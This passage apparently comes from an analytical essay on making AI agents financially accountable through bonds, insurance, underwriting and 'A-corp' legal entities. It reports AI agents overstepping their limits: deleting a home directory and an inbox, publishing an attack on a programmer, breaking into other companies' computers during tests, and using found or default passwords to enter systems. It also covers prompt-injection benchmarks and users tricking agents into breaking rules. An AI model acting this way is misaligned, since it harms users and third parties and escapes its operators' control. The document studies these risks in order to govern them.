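Hua and colleagues assume that the provider installs the recorder faithfully at every point where the agent can act, but they allow that the provider may later hide or alter the trace. The provider is also the party that pays, so it has a reason to leave a risky tool unrecorded. Even a faithfully installed recorder captures only the tool call. In July 2026, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran a mistaken command to delete a user's home directory. A rule could have required the user to approve that exact command, but the verifier could not have determined from the command which files it would delete.

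### What the verifier caught

Hua and colleagues tested their rules on recorded agent runs from three benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. In AgentDojo, the material that the agent reads contains hidden instructions from an attacker, such as an order to send the attacker money. In τ³-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop and must follow a policy document. In ClawsBench, the agent does office tasks in simulated workplace software. A run counts as detected if the verifier finds at least one violation in it.

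| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Detected from original records | Detected from structured records | False alarms in clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 (93.4%) | not tested | 16 of 194 |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 49 (17.9%) | 164 (59.9%) | 1 of 53 |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 3 (37.5%) | 3 of 51, rising to 5 |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) | 6.7%, rising to 7.4% |

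The overall 63.6% is an average of very different results. AgentDojo supplies 60% of the violating runs and suits the method, because an attacker's account is unlikely to be on an approved list. One rule forbade messages containing the specific phishing link used in an attack, and a provider would seldom know that link in advance. On τ³-bench, which is closer to ordinary business, the verifier caught fewer than one violation in five.

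It missed so many because customers gave their consent in conversation, and a program can't reliably determine whether "fine, go ahead" approves a particular refund. So the researchers added a tool through which the agent requests approval for an exact action, and the harness stores the answer as a separate record. Rules that used this record caught violations in 136 runs, and the overall detection rate rose to 79.8%, counting AgentDojo at its original rate. In another 81 runs, detecting the missed violation required judging whether the agent had made up what it told the customer or taken it from a reliable source, which a simple program can't do.

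The ClawsBench result is weak evidence because three language models decided by majority vote which runs contained violations, and in a sample of 30 runs they identified only one of the five in which human annotators had found violations. The models did better on τ³-bench, where they agreed with the annotators on 27 of 30 runs.

False alarms often had the same cause as missed violations. One user asked an agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address in the request. The verifier recorded a violation because the address wasn't on the structured list of recipients.

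A false-alarm rate of 7.4% is a bigger problem if violations are rare. If 100 of 10,000 sessions contained a violation and every user filed a claim, the verifier, at the rates in the table, would uphold about 80 genuine claims and about 730 claims against agents that had broken no rule. Most people wouldn't bother to claim when nothing had gone wrong, but a customer who discovered that the verifier ignored addresses given in conversation could easily make money from false claims.

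### How large the payout must be

These rates can be used in the deterrence condition, where the provider's gain from misconduct is the cost of prevention it avoids. Suppose that preventing one violation costs the provider $100. If the verifier catches 63.6% of violations and every victim files a claim, the payout must be at least $100 ÷ 0.636, or about $157. If the verifier catches 79.8%, the minimum payout falls to about $125. If only half of the victims file, the two minimums double to about $314 and $251.

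False alarms raise the minimum payout further. A provider that prevents a violation may still have to pay for that session, so prevention saves it less than the full expected payout. If everyone files, the minimum becomes about $176 with the original records ($100 ÷ 0.569) and $138 with structured ones ($100 ÷ 0.724). Better records would therefore let a provider offer a smaller payout with the same effect on its behaviour.

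These sums are large enough to make a $100 precaution worth taking, but too small to compensate an owner who has lost $10,000. The provider sets a single payout for each promise, regardless of how much the customer loses. Recourse instead calculates the payout from the damage, such as the number of deleted database rows and the hours of downtime, up to a cap.

### The Agentic Risk Standard

Another proposal spreads the cost among more parties. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, set out the Agentic Risk Standard in April 2026. They include researchers at Microsoft and Google DeepMind, and staff of two companies with a commercial interest in the subject, t54.ai and Virtuals. Safety training makes failures rarer but never rules them out, and in their view users need to know what will happen to their money when one occurs. "Probability is not a guarantee," the lead researcher,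 Wenyue Hua, told Fortune, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*

For some jobs the customer risks only the fee. If the building firm orders a slide deck from an agent, both sides sign an agreement that describes an acceptable result, and the firm pays the fee into escrow. An evaluator compares the finished deck with the agreement, and the fee then goes to the provider or back to the firm.

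Putting the fee in escrow doesn't help when the agent needs the customer's money to do the job. In the paper's example, a user named Andy wants an agent to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The provider's $2 fee goes into escrow as before. An underwriter, a party that accepts a risk for a price, agrees to cover the $10 if Andy pays a $0.20 premium and the provider deposits $1 as collateral. Once both have paid, the agent receives the $10, makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt. If the evaluator finds that the job went as agreed, the provider gets its collateral back. If the agent has lost all $10 in a way the policy covers, the provider forfeits its $1 and the underwriter bears the other $9. At that premium, the underwriter breaks even if about one job in 45 fails completely.

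If the provider refuses to post collateral, Andy can cancel or go ahead at his own risk. The collateral in this example is too small to deter theft. A provider that stole the $10 would forfeit its $1 collateral and $2 fee, leaving it $7 ahead before any court penalty or damage to its reputation. The deposit gives an honest provider some reason to avoid mistakes, but the customer relies mainly on the underwriter for protection and pays for it.

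Hua, Peng and colleagues tested the scheme in a simulation of 5,000 transactions. The amounts varied widely, with a median of about $55, and the average chance of failure was 15%. Each simulated user looked at a provider's last 100 transactions and bought cover if it seemed worth the premium. Providers posted collateral 90% of the time when the underwriter asked for very little, falling to 10% when it asked for the full amount at risk. When a provider refused, half of the users went ahead without cover. The researchers chose these numbers without trying to match any real market.

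With an underwriter that judged every risk perfectly and added no markup, users bought cover in 44.6% of transactions and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended $1,412 in debt. With a 10% markup, it made a profit of $3,419. With a 100% markup, users bought cover in only 12.6% of transactions and their losses fell by 24%. These reductions don't account for the premiums users paid, so users' net savings were smaller.

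Users seemed to do best when the underwriter overlooked every risk. That underwriter charged very low premiums, attracted 82% of transactions and finished $67,483 in debt. This part of the simulation produced the largest reduction in losses, 91%, but it assumes that an underwriter keeps paying claims after it runs out of money.

The simulation also can't show whether collateral makes providers more careful, because each provider's chance of failure was fixed, with or without collateral. Failures fell by 12% to 23% in the tests of different markups, but only because some transactions didn't go ahead when the provider refused to post collateral.

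### Money that sits idle

A bond is useful only if it is large enough to cover claims when they arrive, and until then it earns the provider little or nothing. Bindschaedler and colleagues used a bond of $10,000 for a maximum payout of $1,000. When failures occurred independently, raising the bond above a single payout gave victims no further benefit, and the share of the bond in use fell from 67% to 3% as it grew. But when failures came in bursts, a bond worth ten payouts covered eight simultaneous claims but not sixteen.

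AI providers should expect claims to come in bursts, because copies of one assistant share the same weaknesses. A forger who finds an invoice that fools the building firm's assistant can send it to 200 of the provider's customers on the same morning. If each customer's payout is $10,000, the provider needs a reserve of $2 million. At the 10% a year from the earlier wage example, locking up that sum costs $200,000 annually, even if nobody claims. If the reserve is smaller, verifiable agent insurance pays claims in the order they arrive, and the remaining customers wait for the provider to add money.

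*Tempting the Agent* (2026), which models reputation among agents that can replace their identities, describes the same trade-off, in which a larger stake may make cheating less attractive but honest work more expensive. Akerlof and Katz's workers often couldn't afford a bond, and a start-up may not have $2 million either, so a compulsory bond would favour large providers. Recourse lets a third party post the money, but that party would then have to judge how risky the agent is.

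### Customers who want the agent to fail

A customer might trick the assistant into breaking a rule and then claim the payout. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues accept this because they think an agent should follow its rules whatever a user says to it. Their position has some merit, because the provider is then paying people to find weaknesses, as software companies already do when they reward people for reporting security flaws. A forger would have used the same weakness against an innocent customer.

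Deterrence may require a payout larger than the loss. If the verifier catches 63.6% of violations and half of the victims file, the provider pays for fewer than one violation in three. The payout would have to be about $31,400 for the provider to bear the full $10,000 cost of an average forged invoice. The owner would then be better off if her assistant paid a forger, and could be tempted to forge an invoice herself. The escrow could avoid this by giving her $10,000 and sending the rest elsewhere, but verifiable agent insurance gives the whole payout to the user.

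The provider can use the same trick. Once it knows a reliable way to make its agent misbehave, it can open sessions under another name, claim against its own promise and empty the reserve before real customers file claims. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues reply that everyone can see the empty reserve on the blockchain, so a provider could do this only once before losing its reputation. But even doing it once could leave real customers with unpaid claims.

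### Promises that are easy to keep

Providers write their own promises, so they have a strong incentive to choose ones they expect to keep. A promise to handle suppliers "responsibly" would sound generous but give the verifier nothing to check. Some harms also aren't covered by any objective rule. When a volunteer programmer rejected code from an agent in early 2026, the agent published an article attacking him. A verifier could confirm that the agent had published the article but couldn't determine whether it was defamatory.

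Recourse excludes leaked data, damaged reputations and irreversible transfers, because the parties can't limit or measure the harm in advance. It would probably exclude the forged invoice, which verifiable agent insurance could cover with a list of approved accounts. Neither would do much for the supplier whose records the assistant corrupted after finding a password. Under verifiable agent insurance, only claimants registered before the session can file, and the supplier didn't know about the session.

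If a program can check whether an action breaks a rule, the harness could often run the same check beforehand and block the action, which is much better for the owner than a claim on the bond afterward. With such a block, the bond works more like a warranty. It pays out if the block fails or the provider never installed it, and the customer doesn't have to inspect the software to find out which.

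A promised payout could help customers choose between providers. Suppose two providers each offer $10,000 per violation and pay for 31.8% of violations. If the first provider's assistant breaks the rule in one session out of 100, that provider can expect to pay an average of $31.80 per session. If the second's does so in one session out of 10,000, it can expect to pay about 32 cents. The first provider would have to raise its prices or withdraw the promise.

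### Who feels the loss

In all these schemes, the provider or an underwriter bears the loss rather than the agent. The assistant doesn't own the reserve, and the instance that paid the forged invoice will have ended long before a verifier rules on it. Xu (2026) argues in *The Agent Economy* that nobody can shame an agent or meaningfully fine it, yet suggests that agents post their own stakes.

This is no objection for people who think that only humans and companies can answer for an agent, as long as the company that pays can change how the agent works. But many providers build their assistants on another company's model, and can only tighten the harness or switch models. The company that trained the model has posted no bond, so the most it can lose is a customer.

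## The view that insurers can supervise agents

A provider can post a bond only as large as the sum it can afford to leave idle. An insurer collects premiums from many providers and pays for the few that cause losses, so it can promise more than any one of them could deposit. The insurer also loses money when an agent it has insured does damage, which gives it a reason to inspect the agent before insuring it.

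Rune Kvist, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) on this idea. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reports his comparison with cars, which cost less to insure if they have airbags. Kvist told her that government regulation is "hard to get right" and that AI companies were already retreating from their voluntary safety promises. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, similarly expect premiums tied to safety standards to reward careful developers.

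### Moral hazard and the terms that limit it

Insurance can also make people less careful, because somebody else will pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. The provider in the earlier example would spend $1 million on checking account numbers if it had to repay the $2 million that 200 customers lose to forged invoices each year. If an insurer covers those losses for a flat $2.2 million a year, the provider pays the same premium with or without the check, so it saves $1 million by leaving the check out.

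The insurer can restore the incentive by charging $2.2 million to providers without the check and $200,000 to providers with it. A provider that installs the check is then $1 million better off. But the insurer has to know which providers have the check, so it needs an audit before cover starts and a way to detect whether a provider later switches the check off. Otherwise careless providers will find the policy a bargain and careful ones will stay away, a problem known as adverse selection. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank paper, treats this lack of information as the most basic obstacle. Insurers often can't see which models their customers run, or whether the safeguards they describe exist.

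A deductible, the part of each claim that the policyholder pays, works even if the insurer can't see the safeguards. With a deductible of $6,000, the provider would pay $1.2 million towards its 200 claims, so the check would be cheaper. With a deductible of $4,000, it would pay only $800,000, so it would leave the check out. The insurer would have to make the provider bear at least half of every loss, which would make the policy hard to sell to somebody who wants protection. An exclusion removes some losses from the policy, such as those that occur after a provider disables the check. That may deter the provider, but if it can't pay for the excluded losses, its customers lose their money.

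Liability insurance also pays only what the policyholder legally owes. If the provider's contract caps its liability at $2,400 per customer, the insurer risks at most $480,000 on these invoices and has no reason to insist on a check that costs $1 million.

### What a provider can buy

AIUC combines a standard, audits and insurance. The standard, AIUC-1, draws on frameworks such as the European Union's AI Act and adds safeguards specific to agents. Auditors try to make the agent leak data, invent facts or act dangerously, and the premium is meant to reflect how safe the agent proves to be. In February 2026, ElevenLabs (2026), which makes voice agents for customer service and sales, announced the first policy backed by the standard. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attempts to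 make an agent fail. The policy's limit and premium don't appear to be public.

ElevenLabs announced that companies could now insure agents "just like any other employee". Other insurers seem less sure of the comparison. In Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026), Phil Dawson of the specialist insurer Armilla describes a property company that tried to cover its AI agent as a regular employee and had to buy a special policy instead. Armilla tests a model before insuring it, and refuses to cover medical diagnostics or mental health applications.

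Larger insurers have entered the market too. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. Munich Re, which also insures other insurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report. CSIS puts the highest limits for specialist AI cover at between $25 million and $50 million per customer. The higher figure would repay 5,000 forged invoices of $10,000 each, which is plenty for many providers but far too little for the largest AI companies. OpenAI can reportedly obtain about $300 million of cover in all, while Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors alone cost $1.5 billion. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the billions in cover these companies want are not available anywhere.

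Insurers have very little experience to base their prices on. By the end of 2026, the ElevenLabs policy had been in force for less than a year. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) cites a survey in which one in five insurance professionals knew of clients with AI-related losses, but that figure covers AI of every kind and doesn't show how often agents fail. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, by Li, an actuary, adds that agents leave thin records and don't always behave the same way twice. Li gives the example of an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory, where it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why.

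Insurers may not gain much by waiting for more claims. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report led by AIUC, point out that the length of the tasks agents can complete is doubling about every four months, so old claims will come from agents that few people still use. They would base prices partly on performance tests, as cyber insurers do with tests in which specialists attack a client's systems to find weaknesses. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose using execution traces. An insurer can use a test to estimate how often an assistant pays a forged invoice, but it still has to find out whether the customer's invoices are for $10,000 or $500,000.

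Forecasts of the market differ by a factor of about 100. Kvist predicted a $500 billion market for agent insurance by 2030, while the consultancy Deloitte projected up to $4.8 billion in AI insurance premiums by 2032, according to Newsmax.

Specialist policies also have gaps. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes some that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. A provider that switched to a newer model without telling its insurer could lose its cover. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain, and few providers could fully explain why their model treated a forged invoice as genuine.

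### The retreat from ordinary policies

Most AI cover is what insurers call "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes AI losses, usually because the people who wrote it never thought about them. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. Aon, a large insurance broker, gives the same figure for AI risks generally, but this isn't independent confirmation, since three people from Aon co-wrote the Trout report. AIUC also sells the alternative to silent cover. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) notes that some people in the industry think the warnings are exaggerated and part of a campaign to sell AI policies.

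A customer can't be sure that silent cover will pay. Rosanes notes that the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million in 2024, after criminals used fake video of its executives to persuade an employee to transfer money. The insurer and the customer in such a case could disagree about whether the transfer was voluntary or fraudulent. The owner of the building firm might have the same dispute over her $10,000, because her assistant had permission to make the payment.

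Insurers have begun to remove the ambiguity by excluding AI. Since January 2026, they have been able to exclude injury and property damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies by using standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, whose wording many American insurers use. A review cited by Bloomberg Law found 2,369 such exclusions filed in 49 states by the middle of the year. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the companies that sought permission for AI exclusions, and state regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

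Less cover has disappeared than these numbers suggest. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the law* reports that most large insurers have adopted the standard wording or something broader, while Bloomberg Law describes a limited rollout so far. Both may be right, because an insurer can adopt the wording without using it yet. AIG, for example, told the Journal that it adopts the standard forms automatically, which gives it the option of using an exclusion later. The Insurance Services Office is also considering an exclusion specifically for agents. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has called AI exclusions a "backward step" and plans to advise clients to leave insurers that impose them.

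CSIS describes the exclusions as regulation "by withdrawal". An insurer that won't pay for anything an agent does has no reason to ask whether the agent checks account numbers. The exclusion gives the building firm a strong reason to be careful, but its owner can't audit the model herself.

### After the break-ins

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had attacked other companies' computers during tests. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* found that the incidents had caused no reported damage, so insurers, including MSIG, QBE and Beazley, mostly responded by reviewing the wording of their cyber policies. One difficult case for them is an agent that receives access to a network to repair its weaknesses, then exploits one and exposes private data. The case is difficult because there is no hacker, and perhaps no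 unauthorised access at the start.

When an AI agent breaks into a computer system, the victim is more likely to be insured than the agent's operator. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the law firm Stewarts, explains that a typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access whoever or whatever the intruder is. The operator's cyber policy may not cover an attack on someone else, and its professional liability cover generally requires a claimant to show that the operator itself did something wrong. As of December, Stewarts had not seen wide use of AI exclusions in cyber policies.

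Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* suggests questions for insurers to ask before renewing a policy, such as which systems an agent can reach and which named person is accountable for its instructions. These questions are sensible, but having a customer fill in a form is a weaker check than an audit.

The Financial Times reported in October that insurers and their lawyers were trying to work out whether insurers would have to pay for lawsuits over such incidents. According to Portfolio's *Elszabadult AI-ügynökök, felelős vezérigazgatók?* (2026), a Hungarian account of that report, Aon examined more than 300 legal cases involving AI and concluded that insurers could be liable under several kinds of policy, including crime, cyber and professional liability. Tim Rayner of the insurance data company Verisk argued that responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face led back to OpenAI's chief executive,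 Sam Altman. If shareholders or others sued him, OpenAI could claim on any directors' and officers' insurance it has. Other insurers and lawyers agreed that such a claim was possible in principle, but no court has tested one.

Directors' cover creates moral hazard of its own, because it spares executives much of the cost of their decisions. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse directors' cover because of a safety problem reported inside the company. An executive who knew this might fix the problem sooner or discourage people from putting it in writing.

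### The judgment-proof problem

All of this assumes that a company worries about the loss it insures against. Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets has an agent with a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm. A court could order the firm to pay the full $1 billion, but the firm could pay only $10 million. Its expected loss is therefore $100,000 a year, while the expected harm to everyone else is about $10 million a year.

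A safeguard that costs $1 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $5 million of expected harm. But it would save the firm only $50,000, so the firm would turn it down. The economist Steven Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Such a firm also has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, because full cover would cost at least $10 million a year to protect $10 million of assets against a 1% risk.

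Governments can require the firm to buy insurance, as American states have done with drivers, starting with Massachusetts in 1927. Weil and colleagues recommend this for some uses of AI. If the firm had to insure the full $1 billion, and the insurer priced the risk accurately, the safeguard would cut the premium from about $10 million to $5 million, so the firm would be willing to spend $1 million on it. A firm that couldn't earn enough to pay the premium would close, which may be the right outcome if its work isn't worth the danger.

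The benefit depends on the insurer noticing the safeguard. If the premium is $10 million with or without it, installing it saves the firm nothing, and the firm loses the $50,000 incentive it had without insurance. Compulsory insurance without inspection can therefore make a firm less careful than it would be with no insurance.

With a $50 million policy and $10 million of its own, the firm and its insurer together stand to lose $60 million. The safeguard now saves them $300,000 a year, still well short of its cost. It would pay for itself only if they had at least $200 million at stake. A government also can't compel a firm to buy cover that nobody sells. For risks too large to insure, Weil and colleagues propose that courts award larger punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's loss. Courts could then charge a firm extra for a small accident that might have been a disaster,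 while the firm still has money to pay.

### Many claims from one flaw

Insurance works best when one customer's loss is unrelated to another's. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $10,000 to a forged invoice this year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims, totaling $100,000, and would receive more than twenty in fewer than one year out of 500. It could safely charge each business $120.

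If all 1,000 businesses use the same assistant, many may claim at once, as they can against a bond. At the extreme, there is a 99% chance that nobody claims and a 1% chance that everybody does. The expected cost is still $100,000, but a year in which everybody claims costs $10 million, or more than eighty years of premiums. Real losses fall between these cases, since some customers will notice the forgery or not receive it. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so an insurer can't spread its risk far by signing up customers in different industries.

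A dispute over the number of claims could then decide who pays. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, note that an AI tool's repeated error might count as one claim or as many. Suppose the provider owes 200 customers $10,000 each, and its policy has a $50,000 deductible and a $1 million limit on each claim. The insurer pays $1 million if the 200 losses count as one claim, but nothing if they count separately, because each loss is below the deductible.

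Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses they can't yet insure, including those caused by failures at the companies that supply the models. This exclusion protects insurers from insolvency. But a small provider can't repair somebody else's model, so the exclusion could also remove cover for the accident it most needs to insure.

### The nuclear precedent

Trout and colleagues propose a mutual insurer for the leading AI developers. Its members would cover one another's losses, with government support for the largest disasters. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which has governed compensation for American nuclear accidents since 1957.

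Under that Act, each large nuclear plant carries about $500 million in private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million per reactor. With roughly 95 reactors, this second layer comes to about $15 billion. Congress decides what to do about any harm beyond that. The insurance also covers suppliers and contractors, so victims can collect without establishing which company made the mistake. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to about $71 million in payments and legal costs, all covered by the private insurance. No accident has ever required money from the second layer.

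The scheme would suit AI in some respects. Claimants against an agent face the same confusion over who did what. Developers who had to pay for one another's accidents would also have a reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators founded a body to inspect each other's plants. But there are far fewer leading AI developers than reactors. Three companies would each have to promise $5 billion to match the nuclear fund. A disaster that frightened customers away from AI could weaken all of them when the payments fell due. A fund that size would also cover less than a sixth of the $100 billion catastrophe that Trout and colleagues consider.

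The Act is weaker evidence that insurers can supervise. A federal regulator licenses and inspects reactors, and a safe operator owes the same maximum contribution as a careless one. The Act also caps the industry's liability, so it leaves part of the judgment-proof problem in place by design. CSIS pairs its proposal with licensed auditors and a national record of AI incidents, which would provide more of the supervision.

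### Whether insurers prevent losses

Even if insurers pay claims, they may not prevent accidents. Most business policies last a year, so after a bad year an insurer can raise its prices or leave the market. If it pays for research into safer agents, its competitors also benefit. Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and it raises doubts about whether insurers can supervise agents. CSIS writes that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Yet the same paper says that insurers' conditions determined what corporate security looked like in practice. Both claims can be true only if customers mostly met those conditions, and insurers had no good way to check whether they did.

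Older industries offer better support for this view. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to address electrical hazards, and fire insurers set up the National Fire Protection Association two years later. Since 1959, American car insurers have funded an institute whose crash-test ratings influence how manufacturers design cars. Trout and colleagues also say that a project that pooled medical malpractice claims helped reduce deaths.

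In these cases insurers shared the cost of research and testing, which answers part of the sceptics' objection. They also had help from governments. Fire codes have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them, and drivers must have car insurance however careful they are. An electrical appliance stays much the same after it passes a test, but a provider can replace an agent's model overnight. An insurer would have to test the new model before it reached customers, or at least have the right to suspend cover until it had done so.

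Forged invoices would be a good risk for insurers to start with, because they are common enough to count and easy to simulate. An insurer could send an assistant 1,000 of them before setting the premium. It would learn much less about the chance that the same assistant will find a password and log in to a supplier's accounts, because it may not have thought to test for that.

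## The view that agents should hold assets they can lose

An agent is present for every decision it makes, such as whether to try a password from an old email, while an insurer is not. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) conclude in *How to Count AIs* that the law should also act on agents directly. They would let agents control property so that a court could take it away.

They still want people to pay in many cases, but they think human liability covers only part of the harm. The person behind an agent may be abroad, dead or judgment-proof. Even an owner who is solvent and easy to sue can't prevent something she has no way to foresee. Arbel and colleagues imagine a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Walmart may deserve blame if it hired him carelessly, but few people would accept a legal system that could hold Walmart liable but couldn't punish the employee. He knows what he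 is planning and can prevent the crime by not committing it, while Walmart would have to watch every employee all day.

On their account, AI agents resemble the employee because they pursue goals nobody chose for them. In training, developers reward a model for good answers, and the model generalises from those examples in ways the developers can't fully check. Similarly, a puppy whose owner scolds it for urinating in the living room may learn only that the living room is off limits. The provider's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent reads while it works then also influence its goals. The user could approve every step, but then the agent would save her little time.

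For Arbel and colleagues, an agent has a goal if it keeps adjusting its actions to bring about some result, whether or not it feels anything. They expect a penalty to work if it makes the result harder to achieve and the agent takes that into account.

### Thin and thick identity

A court has to know which agent to penalise. Arbel and colleagues illustrate how hard this can be with a story set in 2030. A householder's AI assistant, a future version of Anthropic's Claude, offers to speed up his internet connection, and he accepts. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself. Some of them consult a service built on an OpenAI model, a group of small open-source agents examines nearby routers, and Amazon's Alexa coordinates the work. Three months later the FBI visits him because his network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's, which the AI agents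 entered with default passwords.

He asks the assistant to investigate. It finds that the small agents consulted a crowd-sourced mapping service called MeshBoost, and that something that identified itself as a particular build of Claude approved one of the routes. Nobody admits to running that copy. MeshBoost claims that its agents only pass on what users tell them. The small agents stopped running months ago.

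Thin identity is a link from an AI's action to the human or company responsible for it. Banks establish a similar link when they check who their customers are. In the story, the FBI could use it to find out whether the mysterious copy was working for the householder, for MeshBoost or for a criminal. People whose agents might cause harm have a motive to hide this link, because they are safer if nobody can trace the agents to them. Starting another copy of a model is also far easier than stealing a person's identity.

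Thick identity defines an AI agent as a lasting unit that has stable goals and that a court could sanction. The original Claude and its seventeen copies might be one such unit, eighteen separate units, or part of a larger unit that includes the OpenAI models.

Whom a court should punish depends on what the agents are trying to achieve. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna always gets the blame for what either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But if both twins are content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to everything Betty does, and may give Betty her savings before a court can seize them. To deter the twins, a court therefore has to punish the guilty one if they are indifferent to each other, and both if they share an aim.

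Each copy of a model may have the goal that customers get help from any of the copies, or the goal of giving that help itself. Nobody can reliably tell which by examining the model's internal workings.

### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues try to avoid the counting problem by creating a legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans own and AIs run. Like an ordinary company, it can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

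Suppose the owner of the building firm sets up an A-corp for her assistant. She enters her name in a public register, contributes $15,000, and gives an AI manager a secret digital key. Whoever holds the key can do anything the A-corp may lawfully do, including spend its money. The manager can also issue limited permissions, called tokens, to other AI agents. For example, a token might let one agent read invoices but not pay them, or let another spend up to $100 until Friday.

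When an instance orders timber, it signs the order with its token. The merchant's software checks the signature against the register in a fraction of a second, much as a web browser checks that it has reached a bank's real website. If the order exceeds the instance's limit, the check fails and the merchant refuses the order.

A properly signed act is legally the A-corp's act. Nobody can later object that a junior instance exceeded its instructions, because the instance has no separate legal existence. If the A-corp breaks a contract, the merchant can sue it and a court can take its money. An investigator can also use the signatures to trace an order from the instance to the manager to the human owner, which provides thin identity.

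An agent can still do harm without signing anything. The assistant logged in to the supplier's accounting system with a password it had found, and the system didn't require a token. The routers in the home network story also accepted default passwords. Arbel and colleagues propose eventually making A-corps compulsory for agents that act in public and requiring businesses to check the credentials of any agent they deal with. Businesses that didn't check might share liability for the harm.

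They don't expect the market to achieve this by itself. A pedestrian hit by an AI-controlled car had no chance to check its credentials, and a money launderer would prefer not to check. But even a legal duty to check wouldn't have protected the supplier unless its software could distinguish an employee from an agent with the right password.

### Why agents would protect the money

Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge because of what they call the "resource constraint thesis", which holds that an agent needs resources to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. Above all it needs compute, the processing time on the chips that run the model, because it can't do anything without it. If the A-corp holds the money and the compute, every fine makes the agent's goal harder to achieve, so nobody has to train the agent to value money for its own sake, which Kolt warned against.

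The manager then has a reason to be careful with its key. An AI with different goals could spend the A-corp's money on those goals, or commit a wrong that the A-corp would have to pay for. In one example, a copy of Claude holds the key and has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul. Another copy, with instructions to book a flight to Copenhagen, asks for access. The Istanbul copy might at first let it only research taxis to the airport, then extend its permissions if it proves useful. Agents with other goals could still work for the A-corp in return for permission to spend a little of its money on their own purposes, just as a stock clerk works for wages without sharing the founder's ambitions.

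Some managers will trust the wrong agents. An A-corp whose agents work against each other will waste its money, run out of compute and stop operating. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave as units with coherent goals, even though nobody has counted the agents inside them or examined those agents' goals. Such an A-corp would try not to injure people, because it would have to pay damages out of money it needs.

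However, selection eliminates A-corps that lose money, and these aren't necessarily the ones that break the law. Suppose an illegal shortcut saves an A-corp $2,000 each time, and a court detects it one time in 20 and takes $10,000. The expected penalty is $500, so A-corps that take the shortcut will grow faster than those that don't. To reverse this, the court would have to take more than $40,000 or detect more than one shortcut in five.

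The argument also requires the agent to have a goal that outlasts the lawsuit. The instance that paid the forged invoice ended with that job, so a fine six months later can't affect it. The fine can matter to a manager that runs the firm's purchasing for years, which might then make every instance phone the supplier before paying a new account. Arbel and colleagues think selection will favour agents that care about the future of their A-corp. They also suggest that developers train models inside A-corps, so that they learn to respond to legal penalties before anyone uses them. That could help, but it relies on the developer to shape the agent's conduct, as human liability does.

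### Roman slaves and arrested ships

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues look for precedents in older law. They treat legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an AI agent could be liable to sanctions without having the right to vote.

In ancient Rome, a slave owner could set aside a fund, called a peculium, for a slave to use in business. The owner's liability for the slave's dealings was limited to the value of the fund. Drawing on work by Heine and Quintavalla, Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium", under which an agent would need registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might do. This would compensate victims whether or not losing the money affected the agent's behavior. The Roman fund also gave slaves an incentive, because some saved enough to buy their freedom. An AI agent couldn't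 buy its freedom, but on Arbel and colleagues' theory it could still use the money to buy compute.

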